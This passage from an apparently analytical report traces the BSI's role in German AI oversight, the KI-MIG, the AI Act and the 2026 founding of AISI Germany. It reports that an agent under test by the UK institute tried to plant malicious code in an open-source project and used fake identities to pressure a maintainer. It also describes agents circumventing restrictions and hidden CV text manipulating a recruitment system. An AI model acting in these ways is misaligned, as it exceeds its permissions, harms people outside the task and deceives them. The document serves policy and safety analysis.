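An agent may take hundreds of actions, deciding on each from what it has just read, whereas the email assistant takes one at a time. The BSI anticipated part of this risk in April 2024, when Alt and colleagues warned that an application able to act on its own might make unwanted purchases or delete emails because it mistook text for an instruction.

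The advice to restrict an application's rights has held up best, because it works regardless of the model's capability or the type of attack. Logging, which the guidance added in 2025, matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an employee cannot watch every step an agent takes and may need to reconstruct what went wrong.

Human approval is harder to apply to agents. A confirmation button suits an assistant that sends a single email, but an agent that asks before each of several hundred actions saves its user little work. The zero trust paper reserves human supervision for critical decisions, which is more practical. Someone must still decide in advance which decisions are critical, and steps that look harmless individually can cause harm in combination.

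The report's risk categories also leave gaps. They attribute harm to faulty outputs, malicious users or attackers, but an agent may interpret its instructions correctly and still get around a restriction because that is the quickest way to finish the job. The nearest entry in the 2025 version, on incorrect responses to inputs, covers models that misinterpret what they read. The definitions in version 2.0 leave a gap too. They describe language models as systems that turn text into text, and the other two categories cover systems that produce images or videos. An agent that reads screenshots and replies in text fits none of these, although the chapter on attacks mentions instructions hidden in images.

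In January 2025, Alt and colleagues saw no evidence that language models had noticeably increased the amount of malware, and thought that generative AI could hardly make up for an attacker's lack of expertise. By 2026, the most capable models could find and exploit software flaws themselves, so a risk analysis that relies on their assessment would be too optimistic.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many organisations use the BSI's advice or whether it makes their systems safer. Organisations have no duty to tell the BSI that they have followed voluntary advice, so it has no ready source of figures. A German housing-industry site hosts a copy of the report's first version, and the Liechtenstein bankers' association hosts the German text of the second. This suggests that the report has circulated, but it does not show that anyone restricted an assistant's rights after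 reading it.

The effect of the recommended measures would be easier to test than their uptake. Researchers could build two versions of the housing department's assistant, one with the measures and one without, and send both the same manipulated emails. They could also remove one measure at a time to find out how much each contributes, which the report's grid does not show.

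## The AI Act, frontier models and the new safety institute, to December 2026

The AI Act is binding, unlike the BSI's catalogues and guidance, and member states needed authorities to enforce it. The BSI was a candidate to supervise AI in Germany. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, the BSI argued that regulation should depend on a system's risk and application. It wanted basic security standards for every AI application on the EU market, and further standards for particular sectors and uses.

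### Why the Bundesnetzagentur became the main authority

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with the law and can act against those that do not. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024) weighed five options for Germany: the BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur, the cartel office, the federal data protection commissioner and a new authority.

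The government chose the Bundesnetzagentur. The summary of its March 2026 bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), says only that other variants were not preferable. The law's design suggests some likely reasons.

Independence is one argument against having the BSI oversee the high-risk AI systems used by police and border authorities. The interior ministry supervises the BSI and is also responsible for the federal police, so the BSI could hardly have offered the same assurance of independence as the body that was chosen. German law gives oversight of these systems to a chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur, made up of its president and vice-presidents, which may not take instructions from anyone.

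The breadth of the task was another argument against giving it to a security agency. Cybersecurity is only one of the Act's requirements for software that ranks job applicants, for example, and the BSI has no mandate to rule on fairness. The government also wanted the responsible authority to support companies. The IEP, a Berlin institute for European politics, describes the German approach as a balance between coherent oversight, Germany's federal structure and innovation (IEP 2026). The Bundesnetzagentur must therefore advise small companies and run at least one "AI sandbox", in which developers can try out systems under supervision.

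### What the KI-MIG gives the BSI

The KI-MIG came into force on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline. Its final text, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority unless the law names another. The exceptions include BaFin, the financial supervisor, for AI in regulated finance, and state authorities for AI used by the states' own public bodies. The Bundesnetzagentur is also the single point of contact and receives complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

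The BSI is not on the list of market surveillance authorities. It has narrower tasks, mostly in sections 3 and 10.

| Provision | The BSI's task | Who else decides |
|---|---|---|
| § 3(2) | Authorise the bodies that assess high-risk biometric systems | The national accreditation body assesses and monitors them; the Commission and other member states can object |
| § 5 | Give expert advice on difficult cases | The Bundesnetzagentur's coordination centre chooses whether to involve the BSI |
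| § 10(2) | Report suspected security failings in high-risk systems | The market surveillance authority decides whether to act, and reports the result to the BSI |
| § 10(2) | Write common rules for checking the cybersecurity of high-risk systems | The Bundesnetzagentur is co-author; BaFin writes separate rules for finance with the agreement of both |
| § 10(3) | Help draft EU guidelines, standards and specifications on AI cybersecurity | The Commission and the European standards bodies adopt them |

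The law assigns the tasks in sections 3 and 10 to the market surveillance authority that Germany names under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products. The BSI carries them out until Germany names that authority. If Germany names the BSI, as the government plans, it keeps the tasks permanently.

If BSI staff discover that a line of hidden text in a CV makes a recruitment system rank that applicant first, the office has to inform the Bundesnetzagentur, which considers whether to open a case. Under the KI-MIG, only the Bundesnetzagentur can then use the powers in section 11, which include demanding documents, inspecting premises, testing the system remotely and ordering the provider to correct or withdraw it. The BSI can still use its separate information security powers, for example to issue a public warning, as it did against Kaspersky. A warning may hurt a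 provider's sales before the Bundesnetzagentur issues any order.

In biometrics, the BSI can refuse to authorise a testing body, or can attach conditions or a time limit to the authorisation. It is less clear whether it can fine a testing body for withholding information. Section 17 lets "notifying authorities", the legal term for authorities that authorise testing bodies, impose fines, but it cites only the sentence on the future Cyber Resilience Act authority, not the one on the BSI's interim role.

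In its statement for a parliamentary hearing on 23 March 2026, the BSI (2026) expressly welcomed the bill and did not ask for more than it offered. It called its cooperation with the Bundesnetzagentur the core of the project and described the common rules for security checks as binding, a word that the final law does not use. These rules probably give the BSI its greatest influence under the KI-MIG, because they shape every security check that the Bundesnetzagentur makes, whereas a report of a suspected failing affects one product.

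The government draft estimated that the BSI would need 13 posts for its new tasks, at a cost of about €2.5 million a year, and that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 43, including support staff. The draft left the funding for both to later budget talks.

Parliament's digital committee approved an amended bill on 10 June with the votes of the governing CDU/CSU and SPD. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the AfD and the Greens voted against it and the Left abstained. The committee added a duty to evaluate the new structure within 18 months, by late January 2028. A second evaluation, due within three years, must consider whether the authorities think they have enough money, technology and staff.

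### Which duties apply, and the Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Act's bans, for example on certain forms of social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the remaining duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot was not postponed.

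The postponement affects the BSI more than the Bundesnetzagentur, because nearly all of the BSI's tasks under the KI-MIG concern high-risk systems. The new timetable gives the BSI until December 2027 to prepare the rules for security checks and contribute to the standards, but providers do not yet have to meet the requirements that those checks will cover.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, from routers to apps, would give the office much more direct power. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, and the main security requirements apply from December 2027. The government's bill to implement the Act would make the BSI the market surveillance authority, which can order a manufacturer to repair an insecure product or take it off the market. The bill was evidently not yet law at the end of July 2026, since the KI-MIG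 still refers to an authority "to be named".

Even this power does not cover every AI product. Under Article 52 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the authorities that enforce the AI Act also enforce the Cyber Resilience Act for products that count as high-risk AI systems. As market surveillance authority, the BSI could therefore order the maker of an ordinary smart speaker to fix a security flaw in its voice assistant, but the Bundesnetzagentur would still decide on the recruitment system with the hidden-text problem.

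### From Claude Mythos to the November situation report

Neither law gives the BSI a right to examine a frontier model before its release. The AI Act leaves the supervision of general-purpose models to the European Commission's AI Office. This became a practical problem in April 2026, when the US developer Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

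The German government was not among the first to receive access to Mythos. The BSI, which had led the government's work on AI security, was in contact with Anthropic, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, a dpa report from June. Contact is much less useful than access, because a developer can describe its model, but staff need to run it to find out which flaws it detects in software that German authorities use. The UK's AI Security Institute had by then published an evaluation of the model's cyber capabilities. The industry association Bitkom cited Mythos as evidence that Germany was poorly prepared, partly because the government did not know in enough detail what frontier models could do.

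In June the US government blocked access to Anthropic's most capable models. Asked about this on 16 June, interior minister Alexander Dobrindt said that Germany had to be able to help shape such technology, or "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims" (DPA, *Minister*, 2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Access can therefore depend on a foreign government as well as on a company, and neither good relations with Anthropic nor a German institute can fully remove that dependence.

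The National Security Council, which the coalition had created the year before, had already approved such an institute on 8 June. It is now called AISI Germany. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) notes that Germany had promised at a summit in Seoul more than two years earlier to support such institutes.

The institute began as a "virtual" body that used existing capacity at the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. In early August, a digital ministry spokesperson reportedly said that this core was already working. The institute officially started in Berlin on 31 August, without a photo call, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

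The BSI covers cybersecurity and the Bundesnetzagentur covers safety more broadly, according to Invest in Berlin, the city's site for investors. Together they examine leading models, especially for cyber risks and, increasingly, for the risk that people lose control of powerful systems. In practice, the two areas can overlap. An AI agent that gets around its restrictions to finish a task raises a question of control, but if it breaks into another computer in the process, it is also a matter for the BSI.

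In October Plattner criticised AI companies' voluntary commitments. This is awkward for AISI Germany, which has no power to compel companies and relies on their cooperation for access to unreleased models. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) sees the same weakness in Britain. An institute that criticises a company too strongly may lose access to its next model. A company can also mention government testing in its reports without disclosing what the testers found.

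The BSI's situation report followed in November and rated the situation "tense to critical". In the same month, the federal government stated that it had not directly proved the use of generative AI in incidents at federal bodies. The two statements are compatible because the BSI's rating concerns the general threat, while the government's statement covers only federal bodies and direct proof. Such proof is hard to obtain because investigators cannot tell from a fraudulent email or malicious code alone whether a person or a model wrote it. They would usually need the attacker's computer or the AI provider's records to be sure.

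The government's statement is therefore weak evidence that attackers are not using AI against federal bodies. But the BSI's rating is not evidence of AI use either, since unpatched software and ordinary criminals can make a threat critical without AI. Investigators would need better evidence to measure AI's contribution, for instance from AI providers that detect misuse of their models.

### The dispute over AISI Germany

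The main argument for starting with existing agencies is speed. The core was at work about two months after the council's decision, whereas a new organisation would first have needed a legal form, premises and staff. The BSI also brought its AI centre and years of work on attacks against models. Some outside researchers also wanted to build on existing institutions. In CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) warns against "another centre" that adds to fragmentation, and proposes an umbrella structure connecting the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur with research, industry and AI developers.

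#### Separation from regulators

Critics think that companies will share less with an institute run by authorities that can act against them. In an example from Pralle and colleagues, a developer shows the institute an unreleased model and discusses its weaknesses. The Bundesnetzagentur learns of them and asks the European Commission to use its enforcement powers against the developer. Developers who expect this may refuse access. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should give the two agencies only general findings on risks and no confidential information about individual developers.

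The BSI has said that AISI Germany will not regulate or supervise markets, but this does not settle what happens to the information the institute receives. Section 9 of the KI-MIG allows the authorities responsible for the AI Act to exchange even business secrets when strictly necessary for their tasks. It is unclear whether this could cover what a developer tells the institute, and a developer's lawyers would probably want a written rule before the developer shared anything sensitive.

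Strict separation also has a drawback. Wählisch warns that without a formal route from evaluation to action, the institute could produce impressive research that changes nothing. If its staff found that a model could help amateurs attack hospitals, someone would have to decide whether to inform the BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur or the AI Office, and when to tell the public. As a compromise, the institute could keep ordinary test results confidential but agree with developers, before they grant access, which serious dangers it must report. Some developers might still refuse access.

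#### Pay and legal form

The institute competes for staff with AI companies. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) calls for at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, with the money released only as the institute recruits top experts. Bitkom's model is the UK institute, which has more than 250 staff and an annual budget of about €76 million. Bitkom's members include AI providers that the German institute might test, so its opposition to any regulatory role for the institute is partly self-interested, though its argument about pay does not depend on that interest.

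A federal rule generally prevents bodies funded by the government from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues, like Bitkom, therefore favour a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government. The precedent is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. A special law lets SPRIND decide for itself when compelling reasons justify higher pay and manage 30 per cent of its annual federal funding more flexibly, including across budget years.

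The legal form alone would achieve little. Pralle and colleagues point out that SPRIND's freedom comes largely from its special law, and that a public authority might be given a similar exemption. A GmbH would not automatically be independent either, because the government as sole owner could appoint its director and issue instructions. In July 2026 the government said that it could not yet give details of the institute's permanent legal structure.

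#### Scope

The National Security Council's decision seems to have dealt mainly with cybersecurity, which suits the BSI. Bitkom wants the institute to also study loss of control, mass manipulation and the misuse of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, but to stay out of employment, consumer protection, data protection and ethics. According to Wählisch, researchers at the DFKI want a much wider remit, including privacy, human oversight and the use of AI in healthcare and policing.

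Pralle and colleagues would also include specialised models, such as those trained on genetic data, which could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. This is a good reason to eventually look beyond the two founding agencies. BSI staff can judge whether a model finds software flaws, but biologists are needed to judge whether its advice on a virus would work. The digital ministry has announced a second phase with more subjects and capacity but has not fully defined either. The wider remit proposed by the DFKI researchers is harder to justify for a small institute, since other authorities already deal with much of it.

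The BSI's experience will be useful whatever the scope, because testing a model can cause harm. In July 2026, agents that the UK institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The UK institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. Wählisch recommends that the German institute strictly limit access and monitor tests continuously, which is close to the BSI's own advice on AI applications.
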